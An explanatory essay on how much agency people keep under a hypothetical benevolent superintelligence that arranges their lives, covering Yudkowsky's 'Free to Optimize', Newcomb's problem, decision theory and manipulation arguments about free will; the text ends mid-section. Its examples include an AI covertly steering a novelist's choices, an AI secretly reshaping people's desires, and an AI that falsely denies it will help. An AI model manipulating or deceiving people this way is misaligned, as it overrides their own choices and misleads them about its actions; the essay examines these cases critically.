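# Human agency under a benevolent superintelligence that settles outcomes in advance

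## What would it mean for a superintelligence to settle how a life turns out?

Agency is a person's capacity to act for their own reasons and to shape what happens by acting. Everyone's agency is limited, because weather, illness and other people determine much of how any life goes. A few philosophers and AI theorists have asked how much agency people would keep if a machine far more capable than any human took their welfare as its goal and began arranging their lives for the better.

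The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), treated this as a problem about help. He uses "optimization" for an agent's ability to push the future towards outcomes the agent ranks highly. A person living by her own strength does this imperfectly, with some grasp of how her actions lead to their consequences. When she gets help, a second agent pushes her future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers miss many of the ways she could influence her future herself, and even parents, who may know much more than their children, cannot predict or manipulate them in fine detail. A superintelligence might leave nothing about her future for her to influence.

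An agent settles an outcome in advance when, before a person has chosen, it considers the ways her life could go, picks one, and acts so that it comes about. Foresight alone does not settle an outcome, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse without bringing it about.

### What the hypothesis assumes

The helper is a superintelligence, which Wikipedia, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yudkowsky sets a stricter test in *Superintelligent*, a reference page he edited with others. In every cognitive domain, the machine must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible, as with perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Both definitions cover the skills relevant to human agency, which are forecasting people and arranging their surroundings.

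Bostrom's sense of "superintelligence" is the one that matters for agency, but American readers may know the word in another sense. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers every system that American law already calls AI.

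The superintelligence is also benevolent by stipulation, which sets aside the questions of whether anyone could build such an AI and whether it might have other motives. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI with benevolent goals, and the "Friendly AI" of *Free to Optimize* is one. The superintelligence can also predict what people will do, well enough in Yudkowsky's main example to forecast a person's earnings to the dollar.

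All of this is hypothetical and describes no present system. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) likewise assumes, for its scenario, that superintelligence arrives, and invites readers who think this mistaken to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. It also suggests that people might badly want a superintelligence's help, because it could greatly improve health, lifespan and subjective well-being. People who refused that help to preserve their agency would give up the chance of these improvements.

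Benevolence alone does not answer the question. If steering her own life is good for a person, an AI that wants what is good for her will let her steer, but it has to know what would count as leaving her that agency. People who value agency do not all mean the same thing by the word. Yudkowsky thinks that once people can state firmly what they value in this matter, building an agent that respects it is "a mere matter of Friendly AI". But stating it firmly is difficult, as is building the agent.

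### Dependence and determinism

A result depends counterfactually on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different result. For example, a traveller sets her alarm and catches the six o'clock train. She would have overslept and missed it without the alarm, so her catching the train depends on her setting the alarm. But when a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a timer, the green light doesn't depend on her choice, because it would have come on at the same moment if she hadn't pressed the button.

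Philosophers have built theories of causation on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives the basic formula as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred", and names David Lewis's 1973 theory as the best known. According to the entry, Lewis assessed such statements by comparing the similarity of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Roughly, one takes the worlds in which the traveller leaves her alarm unset but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one, and checks whether she catches the train. If she has a devoted brother in the next room who would have woken her, he is in those worlds too, so she catches the train and the result no longer depends on the alarm. A superintelligent helper is like that brother, but it can affect far more of her life.

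Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In a row of dominoes, for example, the spacing of the pieces, the push on the first one and the laws of mechanics fix that the fortieth will fall. Its fall still depends on the other dominoes, because it would stay up if the thirty-ninth were removed. A deterministic world can therefore be full of counterfactual dependence. Whether the traveller catches her train can depend on whether she sets her alarm, even if physics fixed long ago that she would set it. Determinism leaves this dependence in place, but a helper can break it by rearranging things in response to what she does or what it expects her to do.

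### Five ways to steer a novelist

Steering means acting on a person or her circumstances to bring about a chosen result in her life. Suppose a woman is writing a novel and hopes people will read it, and a benevolent superintelligence has the same aim for her. It could pursue that aim in at least five ways.

It could improve the general rules of the world she lives in. Publishing contracts become short enough to understand, say, and nobody loses a year of work to a curable illness. The changes apply to everyone and what she makes of them is her own affair. This is the form of help Yudkowsky proposes, though he claims only that any better solution ought to be at least this good. His model is gravity. People do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that it does not adapt itself to individuals; they learn how it works and build accordingly. Rules that were equally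 stable, and simple enough to understand, would let people plan their own futures around them. He takes the idea from law, where one reason for courts to follow precedent is that people can then foresee the legal consequences of what they do. (Modern legal systems do badly by this standard, he adds, since no single person can know all the regulations.)

Some commenters on the essay doubted this. One argued that the improvements people actually want are complicated, so the rules might be too complex for anyone to use the way people use gravity. Another replied that only the rules have to make sense to humans, however alien the process behind them is. That seems right, although it assumes that good, simple rules exist. A third objected that knowing an AI had made the rules easier than independent life would take away all reason to work.

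The AI could give the novelist resources instead of changing the rules, such as three years' income whether or not she writes. This would be a flat gift, meaning help of a fixed size that does not depend on what the person does.

Or it could guarantee a minimum. Suppose the AI will ensure that the novel has at least 10,000 readers. If 9,000 people would read it without the AI's help, the AI tells another 1,000 who would enjoy it about the book. If nobody would, the AI recruits all 10,000. This is a top-up policy, which makes up the difference between what a person would otherwise have and a set level. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI that tops up someone's earnings to a million dollars.

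The AI might also guarantee nothing and give nothing, and act only on a forecast of her choices. It foresees that she will abandon the novel in March, but that she would keep going if an old teacher wrote to her in February. So it arranges for the teacher to come across her address. The letter arrives, she thinks it over, and she carries on. Nobody has threatened her, deceived her or offered her anything, and she finishes the novel because the AI knew how she would respond to a letter.

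Finally, the AI could change her desires, either by strengthening her taste for the kind of story that many people buy or by making her content with an audience of forty. Yudkowsky is wary of changing people, even to undo the bad effects of helping them. He says he tries to think of ways to modify environments before he imagines modifying people, and that people might want to change themselves slowly.

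How much help a person gets is separate from how closely the helper steers her. One of the essay's commenters used state benefits as a comparison. The commenter would much rather have fixed rules that pay a set amount each week for a set number of weeks, under published conditions, than an official who decides case by case how much each claimant deserves or whether the money would encourage laziness. The fixed payment could well be larger than what the official would give. The commenter disliked having a well-meaning and powerful person try to shape people for their own good.

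### Two dangers of strong help

Yudkowsky names two things that can go wrong when a much stronger agent helps a weaker one. One is that the help can be strong enough to remove the link between the good result and the person's own choices. Suppose the AI will secure 10,000 readers for the novel whatever the manuscript is like. A careful fourth draft then brings the novelist no more readers than a careless first one, unless it would attract more than 10,000 on its own. Above 10,000 the link survives, and a brilliant book may still find 50,000 readers while a dull one gets only the guaranteed 10,000. The higher the AI sets the minimum, the more of the link it removes, and a minimum above anything she could reach alone removes all of it.

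The other danger is that a person may believe the help is so reliable that she stops making an effort herself. The novelist who counts on her 10,000 readers skips the fourth draft because she sees no point in it.

Either trouble can occur without the other. If the guarantee is secret, the link is cut but she works as hard as ever. If she hears a false rumour of a guarantee, the book is ruined because she slackens, even though the link is intact. An unconditional guarantee weakens the link by definition, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. Whether people slacken is a question of fact, and Yudkowsky offers little more than common observation to answer it. Some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. An heir with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do, but his remaining motives may be too weak to make him do them. Yudkowsky grants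 that genes matter as well as upbringing and that not every overhelped child suffers. He also mentions a published remark that organisms, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, but he warns that the principle cited in its support seems to concern something else and that the result may be bogus. None of this shows how common or how severe the slackening would be.

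If the harm comes from people believing that an AI will help them, the AI could deny that it will help and then step in anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this approach did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the American central bank. A superintelligence might deceive better, but he still rejects the idea because people can want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. The deception would also only keep people from trying less hard. The AI would still secure the result, so the evenings the novelist spent on a fourth draft would make no difference to it.

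These two dangers don't arise with every way of steering on the list. With the teacher's letter, the novel's success still depends on the novelist's decision to carry on, because the AI has no plan to finish the book for her, and she has not relaxed, because she doesn't know of any help. When the AI reshapes her desires, her choices may be as effective as anyone's, and she may work harder than before. Anyone who objects to these two forms of help needs another explanation of what the novelist has lost.

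### Four things that "meaningful agency" may mean

A person who asks for meaningful agency may be asking that the result depend on what she does. A novelist has this kind of agency if a worse book, or no book, would have found fewer readers. Yudkowsky worries about losing it in a future that is "no longer counterfactually dependent on my decisions".

She may want the credit to be hers, which is different from wanting the outcome to depend on her choices. Suppose she picks a pen name at random, a clerk confuses it with a famous one, and the mistake puts her book in front of thousands of people. Her readership depended on her choice of name, but it is not her achievement. Now suppose she writes every page unaided while an AI stands ready to write the same pages if she stops. The book would have existed either way, yet there is a good case for calling it her work. Credit seems to have more to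 do with how something came about than with what would have happened otherwise.

Others claim that a person's life goes better if she has steered it. Someone could admit that the novelist has lost both dependence and credit and still ask how that harmed her, since she has her readers. Yudkowsky answers that this varies with the goal. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would want the cure found and would not care whether he or an AI found it. Other goals matter partly because of how a person reaches them, as steps in what he calls a "eudaimonic journey", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. The novelist may care a great deal who found the ending of her book, though presumably not who mends her roof, and a benevolent AI would have to tell these cases apart.

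Finally, she may want to be free of another's power. A superintelligence might never touch her life. Her readers would depend on her work, the credit would be hers, and her life would be better for it, but the AI could still change any of this tomorrow if its judgement of her good changed. For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, being exposed to such a power is domination, whether or not anyone uses it. This complaint is about the AI's position more than its actions, so the AI can't meet it simply by doing less for her. Yudkowsky's world of improved rules is meant to be "free of meddling gods", but it may not satisfy her if an AI there could still meddle and has so far chosen not to.

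## If an AI tops up what I earn, how much of the result is mine?

It is hard to divide a novel's readers between the author and her helper. Money is easier to count, and Yudkowsky's example of a guarantee uses it. In *Free to Optimize*, an ultrapowerful AI studies a man's mind and surroundings and forecasts that he will earn $999,750 if it leaves him alone. It wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250 and leaves. He then earns $999,750, as he would have anyway, and ends up with exactly $1,000,000. How much of the result did he achieve by his own strength?

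Yudkowsky presents two answers in a dialogue. One is that the man made 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied the other 0.025%. The other is that he would have ended up with $1,000,000 whatever he did, because if he had done no work, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million. On this view, his attempt to steer his own future was an illusion.

A defender of the accounting view can reply that the result did depend on the man's work. The AI gave him $250 and left, and if he had then stayed in bed all year, he would have only that $250. A defender of the policy view answers that the AI would never have given $250 to a man who was going to stay in bed.

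### Five arrangements compared

Comparing several levels of earnings makes the disagreement easier to follow. The table shows the man's final wealth if he earns nothing, $999,750 or $1,500,000, under each of five assumptions about the AI's payment. For simplicity, we assume the payment doesn't change how hard he works.

| The AI's payment | He earns $0 | He earns $999,750 | He earns $1,500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
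| $250, held fixed | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,250 |
| Whatever tops him up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| A flat gift of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $2,500,000 |
| Whatever brings his total to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| Half of any shortfall from $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $999,875 | $1,500,000 |

People who hold the accounting view assume the fixed $250, so every dollar the man earns adds a dollar to his wealth, and a year of idleness costs him $999,750. People who hold the policy view assume that the same AI tops up his earnings to a minimum. His work then increases his wealth only if he earns more than that minimum, as with the novelist's guaranteed readers. If he does, the AI pays him nothing, and whether the unused guarantee still takes anything away from him is a separate question.

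In Yudkowsky's argument, the defender of the accounting view asks sarcastically whether an AI that gave the man a million dollars outright would have interfered with his life less than the AI that gave him $250. Yudkowsky has the other side say yes, because although the flat gift is four thousand times as large, every dollar the man earns still adds a dollar to his wealth. On this view, the AI with the bigger gift helped him more and "constrained your destiny less". The accounting view counts the flat gift as the greater interference, since the man supplied 99.975% of his wealth under the top-up and slightly less than half of it under the flat gift.

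These rankings measure different things. One commenter on the essay argued that the accounting view is correct because we find out how much the AI helped by asking how much money the man would have had without it. The view is correct about how much the AI helped, since without it he is $250 poorer in one case and a million dollars poorer in the other. But to find out how much the result depends on the man, we have to keep the AI in place and change what he does.

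Dependence comes in degrees, as the last row of the table shows. If the AI pays half of any shortfall, each extra dollar the man earns below a million cuts the AI's payment by fifty cents, so he ends up fifty cents better off. One can measure dependence by dividing the change in his final wealth by the change in his earnings. If his earnings rise from nothing to $999,750, this ratio is 1 for the fixed $250 and for the flat gift, 0.5 for half the shortfall, and 0 for the top-up and for the exact total. If they rise from nothing to $1,500,000 instead, the ratio is a third for the top-up and two thirds for half the shortfall, because neither pays anything once he earns more than a million.

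The size of the AI's gift is a poor guide to how much the man's final wealth depends on his earnings. If he earns $999,750, a gift of half the shortfall is only $125, yet it leaves his wealth more dependent on his earnings than the $250 top-up does. If the AI gives everyone a flat million, his wealth rises and falls dollar for dollar with his earnings. If it wants him to have exactly $1,999,750 and has worked out that a million will get him there, he would have had the same wealth whatever he earned. (Had he been going to earn more than $1,999,750, this AI would have had to take money away from him.) His work, the gift and his final wealth are the same in both cases, so he could not tell from his bank statement which AI he was dealing with.

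The timing of the payment also matters. If the AI waited until the end of the year and then made up any shortfall, the man's idleness would cause a larger payment, and both sides would agree that work that earned him less than a million made no difference to his wealth. They disagree because the AI pays first, based on a forecast, so the man already has the $250 when he decides whether to get up.

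### Newcomb's problem

In the dialogue, the policy view's defender justifies the claim about the idle man by saying "I one-box on Newcomb's Problem". The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a woman who faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor forecast one-boxing and is empty if it forecast two-boxing.

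There is a good argument for taking both boxes. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing she does now will change that. If it is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque box. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. This is a dominance argument, meaning that one option does better however the facts turn out.

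There is also a good argument for taking one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000.

The man's $250 is like the contents of the opaque box. The AI settled the amount by forecasting him, and he can't alter it now. Under causal decision theory, people should choose by what their acts would cause, so the payment is held fixed, and had he stayed in bed, he would have had $250. One-boxers like Yudkowsky let the forecast vary with the choice, so had the man been going to stay in bed, the AI would have predicted it and paid him a million. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports a common opinion that the right answer to the puzzle is determined by whether the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice.

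Ordinary speech allows both ways of talking. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines a person standing on a high roof with no safety net below. A friend says that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would live. Neither seems to have said anything false. The friend holds fixed the absence of a net, while she holds fixed her wish to live. Gallow calls the friend's kind of statement a causal counterfactual, because it holds fixed whatever the jump does not influence. Her statement "backtracks", because it also changes something before the jump. Likewise, "he would have had $250" and "he would have had a million" can both be true of the man.

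### Two experiments on the same man

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates a decision from the decision rule that produces it. The man's decision is whether he works this year. His rule might be to work unless he is ill, or never to work if someone else will pay. The rule influences both the decision and the forecast, because the AI predicts him by studying how he decides. The decision comes after the forecast, so it can't influence it.

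One can therefore change the man in two places. Changing only his decision gives

E[wealth | do(decision = idle), payment = $250] = $250

where E stands for the expected value and "do" means that someone sets the decision from outside instead of letting the rule produce it. The forecast and the payment stay as they were. This is causal dependence, and there is plenty of it, since work makes a difference of $999,750. Changing his rule gives

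E[wealth | do(rule = never work)] = $1,000,000

because the AI studies the new rule, forecasts no earnings and pays the whole million. This is policy-level dependence: how the result varies with a person's choices when the helper's response can vary too. Under the top-up there is none below a million.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a kind of trial that could measure each quantity, and it could easily be adapted to a thousand men like this one. To measure causal dependence, experimenters would wait until the AI had paid each man $250 and left. They would then draw lots, by a method the AI could not have foreseen, and keep half of the men at home for the year. Those men would finish with $250 and the others with $1 million. To measure policy-level dependence, the experimenters would draw lots before the AI made its forecasts, and somehow give half of the men the rule of never working.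 All thousand men would finish with $1 million.

### Which dependence counts?

The best case for the causal side starts from the idea, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that decisions are for producing good outcomes rather than evidence of them. In an example from Brian Skyrms, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who gives up smoking gains evidence that she is less likely to get cancer, but her health doesn't change. Similarly, the idleness of the man in bed might be a sign that an AI of this kind had paid him well, but it doesn't add any money to his account. The argument holds even if the predictor is perfect, because the woman facing the boxes would still have had another $1,000 if she had taken both.

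One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce's answer in an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets no million, while her friend Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the million. Joyce argues that Rachel can wish she were the type of person the predictor rewards and still have been right to take the $1,000, because the million was never available to someone of her type. She envies Irene's options, but that doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky is unpersuaded. The predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasoning, so he thinks Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which she could have made herself. Two-boxers also disagree among themselves about why they are right. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, rejects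 the usual dominance argument and defends taking both boxes on other grounds.

The fullest case for letting the forecast vary comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. An accurate model of a person is like the second calculator, so if her reasoning came out differently, the model's output would too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence". A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, which is why they recommend smoking in Skyrms's example and taking one box in Newcomb's. They add a test that a causal decision theorist ought to accept. If she were offered a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor made the forecast, she would accept, because the commitment would cause the million to be there. She would decline a binding commitment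 not to smoke, because it would do nothing about the lesion. The two cases must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision.

A further argument concerns language. If a predictor is never wrong, it sounds natural to say both that the predictor would have predicted one-boxing if the woman took one box and that the predictor would have predicted two-boxing if she took both. Causal decision theorists have to count one of those statements as false. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that this is doubtful as an account of English.

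If a decision procedure leads to working, it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it led to idling is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such questions. They call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, though they expect the difficulty to be technical.

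The man's case is harder for the policy view than Newcomb's original problem, because he can see the money. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking only one box when its contents are hidden. When both boxes are transparent, it means taking both, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If the AI had left its payment in a sealed envelope, staying in bed would be evidence that the envelope held a million. With $250 in his hand, the man already knows the amount, so his choice is not evidence about it. The theories that still recommend one box are those that pick a whole rule without taking account of what the chooser has seen.

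Such theories look less strange in a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert. He will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. Paying gains her nothing once she is safely there, but the driver leaves behind travellers who would refuse to pay for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is the same choice as leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although many people would pay the driver but take the $1,000.

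This way of choosing has an awkward result when applied to the top-up. Suppose the man dislikes work, cares about money, and knows the AI's policy. If he chooses a rule, he sees that working and idling both lead to a million dollars, so he idles, and the AI, having foreseen this, pays him in full. If he is a causal decision theorist, he sees that he has $250 and will get nothing more unless he works, so he spends the year working and ends up with the same million.

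The policy view does not depend on one-boxing being right. Causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box in advance, because the disposition causes the favourable prediction. They can also accept that the AI would have paid the man a million if he had been an idler when it studied him. In the classification by MacDermott and colleagues, a theory that considers only ordinary physical causation but evaluates rules instead of single acts recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky makes the policy view look more controversial than it is by resting it on Newcomb's problem.

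The remaining dispute is whether a change in the man's rule counts as a change in his choices. This morning he can decide whether to get up, but not what sort of person he was last week, which favours the causal answer for a single decision. Over a working life, the policy-level answer seems better, because his habits of deciding are most of what he contributes, and the AI has arranged for all of them to lead to at least a million. Even so, "illusion" is too strong a word, because in the experiment with the thousand men, those who stayed at home after the AI had left were $999,750 poorer.

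### Does his good depend on the AI's private reasoning?

On the policy view, the flat million leaves the man steering his own finances, but the million that an AI calculated to bring him to exactly $1,999,750 does not, although he gets the same money and does the same work. The accounting view's defender finds this "a bit scary", because the man's good would depend not only on what he gets and what the AI does, but also on how the AI reached its decision. A benevolent AI could find the perfect gift and still wrong him by the way it found it. This complaint about how the AI decided is especially awkward for a one-boxer. In his earlier essay, Yudkowsky defended one-boxing on the ground that rational agents should win, and that no particular way of reasoning deserves loyalty for its own sake.

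Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes care only about getting a result and sometimes also care about how they get it. With curing cancer, only the cure matters to him, but with making a million dollars, his own effort is part of what he wants. An AI that gave him the million without the effort would leave out that part.

This deals with the charge of inconsistency. The policy view's defender says, "My utility function is not up for grabs," meaning that a theory of rational choice should help people get what they value, not dictate their values. Yudkowsky had used almost the same words in the earlier essay to reject the suggestion that people should change their values to suit a theory. If a man values having steered his own life, then steering it himself is part of winning.

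It answers the practical worry less well, since an AI can hardly help someone whose welfare depends on every detail of its thinking. Yudkowsky also replies briefly that decisions come from algorithms, so different reasoning tends to produce different actions. An AI that was not doing just what it took to bring the man up to a million would probably not have chosen exactly $250.

One commenter improved on this by suggesting it would be clearer to say that what matters is how the AI would have acted if the man had worked more or less hard, and to leave out its algorithm. This removes most of what was scary. Two AIs with different internal workings would be equally acceptable if they responded to his choices in the same way, just as two tax offices are if they apply the same schedule. An AI could publish its schedule in advance, and other people could check its payments against it. Each row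 of the table is such a schedule.

The commenter's refinement was that the difference between the final outcomes should be commensurate with the difference in the man's actions. Some condition like this is necessary because more dependence does not always mean more control. If an AI paid a million dollars to anyone who earned at least $999,750 and nothing to anyone who earned less, a man who stopped one dollar short would lose $1,000,001. His wealth would depend enormously on his work at that point, but he would have less control over it than someone whose wealth rose by one dollar for each dollar earned. The commenter did not say how to measure an action against an outcome, which is easy with dollars and much harder with something like a friendship.

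The proposal also has to cover how the AI chooses the schedule. Suppose the AI foresees that the man will earn $999,750, wants him to finish with $1,999,750, and so announces a flat gift of $1 million. The announcement is honest, and if he worked less after hearing it, he would have less. But if the AI had foreseen lower earnings, it would have announced a larger gift. His total was going to be $1,999,750 whatever the AI forecast, so at the policy level this is the same as the exact-total arrangement. An AI could avoid this by settling its rules before forecasting any particular person's life.

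Another commenter objected that the policy view leaves out most of the result. If the man works, the AI gives him very little and he goes on to earn riches. If he does nothing, the AI gives him a fortune and he stays idle. These are very different futures, and he decides between them. The commenter found it hard to believe that someone could be indifferent to how he became wealthy yet care so much about how the AI had settled on its payment.

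The objection has force against a man who cares only about the total, because he has the total he wanted. It also narrows the loss for a man who wants to have earned his money, because under the top-up he can still earn $999,750 or fail to. But he can't make his having a million dollars depend on his work. Some people do want that, such as a father who wants his family to be secure because of what he did. If security means having at least a million dollars, though, a flat gift of a million takes this away from him as completely as the top-up does, since his family would be secure even if he never worked. Under the half-shortfall arrangement, he would have to earn the full million himself to make them secure.

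## Is being steered by an AI different from being determined by physics?

A determinist may question why guaranteed outcomes are a worry. If the past and the laws of nature already fix what a man will earn this year, an AI that settles his wealth in advance seems to take away nothing he had. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself in the dialogue of *Free to Optimize*.

The defender of the policy view answers that the man is part of physics. Physics determines his earnings partly through him, since he earns the money by thinking about whether to go to work and then going. His deliberation matters to the result in the same way that one falling domino matters to the next.

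Yudkowsky thinks the objection mixes up two pictures of time. In one, all of history is laid out at once, and no moment acts before another. In the other, events happen in order, and the past produces the future only through the present. The objector pictures events happening in order but imagines the past fixing the future before the present "gets a chance". But an AI does act first if it looks over the ways a man's year could go and picks one before he has considered them.

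This answer is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists say that to be free, a person must act on desires she endorses on reflection. Others say she must be able to respond to reasons, so that she would have acted differently given a good enough reason. A person can meet either condition in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists think neither is enough if events before her birth ensured everything she would ever do.

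Yudkowsky's answer is a strong objection to the guarantee of 10,000 readers, which bypasses the novelist. It is weaker against the letter from her old teacher, because the AI is also part of physics and gets the novel finished through her deliberation. If physics takes nothing from her because it works through her, the same seems true of this AI. The AI still differs from physics in having chosen the result.

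### Knowing a decision, carrying it out and choosing it

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that a superintelligence no more makes human decisions unnecessary than the laws of physics do, and treats the two cases as the same puzzle about free will. To have agency, a person needs influence over her actions. She doesn't automatically lose it when something else also influences them, knows in advance what they will be, or carries them out for her, even without her knowledge. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* makes the same argument. If a machine simulates someone's behaviour, the person is still the reason for the behaviour.

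A secretary might know her employer so well that she declines his invitations before he has opened them. He still decides which parties he misses, and she only carries out his decisions, because she would have accepted any invitation he would have accepted.

People can lose their agency. The essay mentions someone whose body is destroyed and someone so gullible that other people influence her actions more than she does. A superintelligence could alter a person so deeply that her decisions would no longer be hers. To work out which decisions are a person's own, the essay starts with the example of a computer program. A computer has to follow the program's steps, because if it changes one, it is running a different program. People are less self-contained, since different events would lead the same person to live very different lives.

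One proposed solution is to consider all of a person's hypothetical histories, the life stories she could have under every possible influence, in as much detail as one likes. Luck and other people partly determine which of these lives she gets, but the whole collection depends only on her. Similarly, the course of a chess game depends partly on a player's opponent, but a complete list of the moves she would make in every position depends only on her.

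The next step is to set aside the histories in which something has replaced her judgement. If a machine rewrites her brain, the decisions that follow are not her legitimate decisions. The remaining histories might include some with no superintelligent AI and no "supercompetent swindlers", and some in which she gradually gets better at thinking, using tools that don't intrude on her. Her decisions in these histories, taken together, are the standard for what she would legitimately decide. Someone has to judge which histories to keep and how to combine them, and these judgements are meant to come mostly from the person herself, from within the histories. The procedure should settle at a point where her decisions support the standard that picks them out.

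If this is right, a superintelligence can find out what she would decide, but it can't decide for her, because if it steers the histories towards an answer, the answer is no longer hers. The author thinks that what she would decide without steering is a firmer basis for her values than whatever she might ask for if she suddenly found herself in a superintelligent world.

Under this test, the novelist's decision to carry on after her old teacher's letter looks legitimate when taken alone. The letter doesn't rewrite her brain, and there must be many ordinary histories in which an old teacher writes and she carries on. But the AI looked over a range of histories, including some in which she gave up, and picked one that ended the way it wanted. An AI that could pick freely like this could get almost any decision she was capable of making without tampering with her mind. So the histories have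 to be judged together. If she gives up the novel in most of them and is content, the AI can't use the one with the letter to show that the decision was hers. If she gives up in most of them and regrets it for years, the letter looks more like help with something she wanted.

If the novelist becomes a vet in half of her histories, the test needs a rule for how those histories bear on the others, and the author gives none. The test also doesn't guarantee that the actual novelist decides anything, since an AI could consult the histories and act on the result. The author accepts this, and says that a person could keep her influence even from within worlds that a superintelligence only imagines, though this may be "too unapologetically transhumanist" for most readers. This is unlikely to satisfy a novelist who wants to decide for herself whether to finish her book.

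A commenter objected that a superintelligence would probably undermine free will in another way, because people would defer to it instead of developing and keeping their skills. If controlling short-term urges is a skill, the commenter argued, people would never fully develop it. The author replied that the essay addressed a different claim, that people would naturally no longer be needed to arrange their own influence. The histories help with that claim because they can include lives in which the person kept her skills. But willpower in a hypothetical life doesn't help a person who can no longer resist an urge.

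Yudkowsky's complaint conflicts with the essay's main argument less than it seems to, because the two are about different kinds of AI. The essay's main argument is about an AI that forecasts a person's decision and carries it out, so a different decision would have led to a different result. Yudkowsky is complaining about an AI that chooses the result and adjusts its help to fit, in which case a different decision might have led to the same result.

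### Two arguments that planning is no worse than physics

Some philosophers deny that it matters whether anyone chose the result. Their manipulation arguments are meant to show that being determined is no better for responsibility than being covertly set up by another agent. The best known is Derk Pereboom's four-case argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each case, a man called Plum murders a woman for selfish reasons. He thinks it over, acts on desires he endorses, and would have held back if his reasons had been different enough, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions.

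In Case 1, neuroscientists act directly on Plum's brain to make him reason selfishly, and he decides to kill. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason in a way that leads to the murder, but they leave him alone as an adult. In Case 3, nobody tampers with his brain, but his family and community trained him so strictly as a child that he reasons the same way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

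Pereboom's first premise is that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. His second is that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom is concerned with what he calls basic desert, meaning that a person deserves blame or praise just for what he knowingly did, whether or not blaming or praising him would do any good.

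In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in a deterministic world in thirty years. From the state of the world and its laws, she works out that a fertilised egg with a particular make-up, placed in a particular woman, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates the egg and does nothing more. The man, Ernie, grows up sane and self-controlled, and thirty years later he thinks carefully and does what she planned.

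The argument's first premise is that Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible, because of how Diana made him. The second is that the origin of his egg makes him no more or less free or responsible than a man who grew from an ordinary egg in the same world. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic world is free or responsible. Mele presents the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

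Diana closely resembles the hypothetical superintelligence. She foresees and arranges Ernie's life without ever forcing him or lying to him. If there is no relevant difference between Ernie and an ordinary man, either both are free or neither is. Anyone who thinks an AI like Diana would take something from Ernie that physics alone would not has to reject the second premise and explain the difference.

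### Accepting that the planned agent is responsible

Michael McKenna rejects the first premise instead, in what he calls the hard-line reply. He starts with Case 4, arguing that someone undecided about determinism should treat it as an open question whether the ordinary Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, the question should be open in Case 1 too. She may feel sure that the neuroscientists' Plum isn't responsible, but she should trust that feeling less when she considers how many compatibilist conditions he meets.

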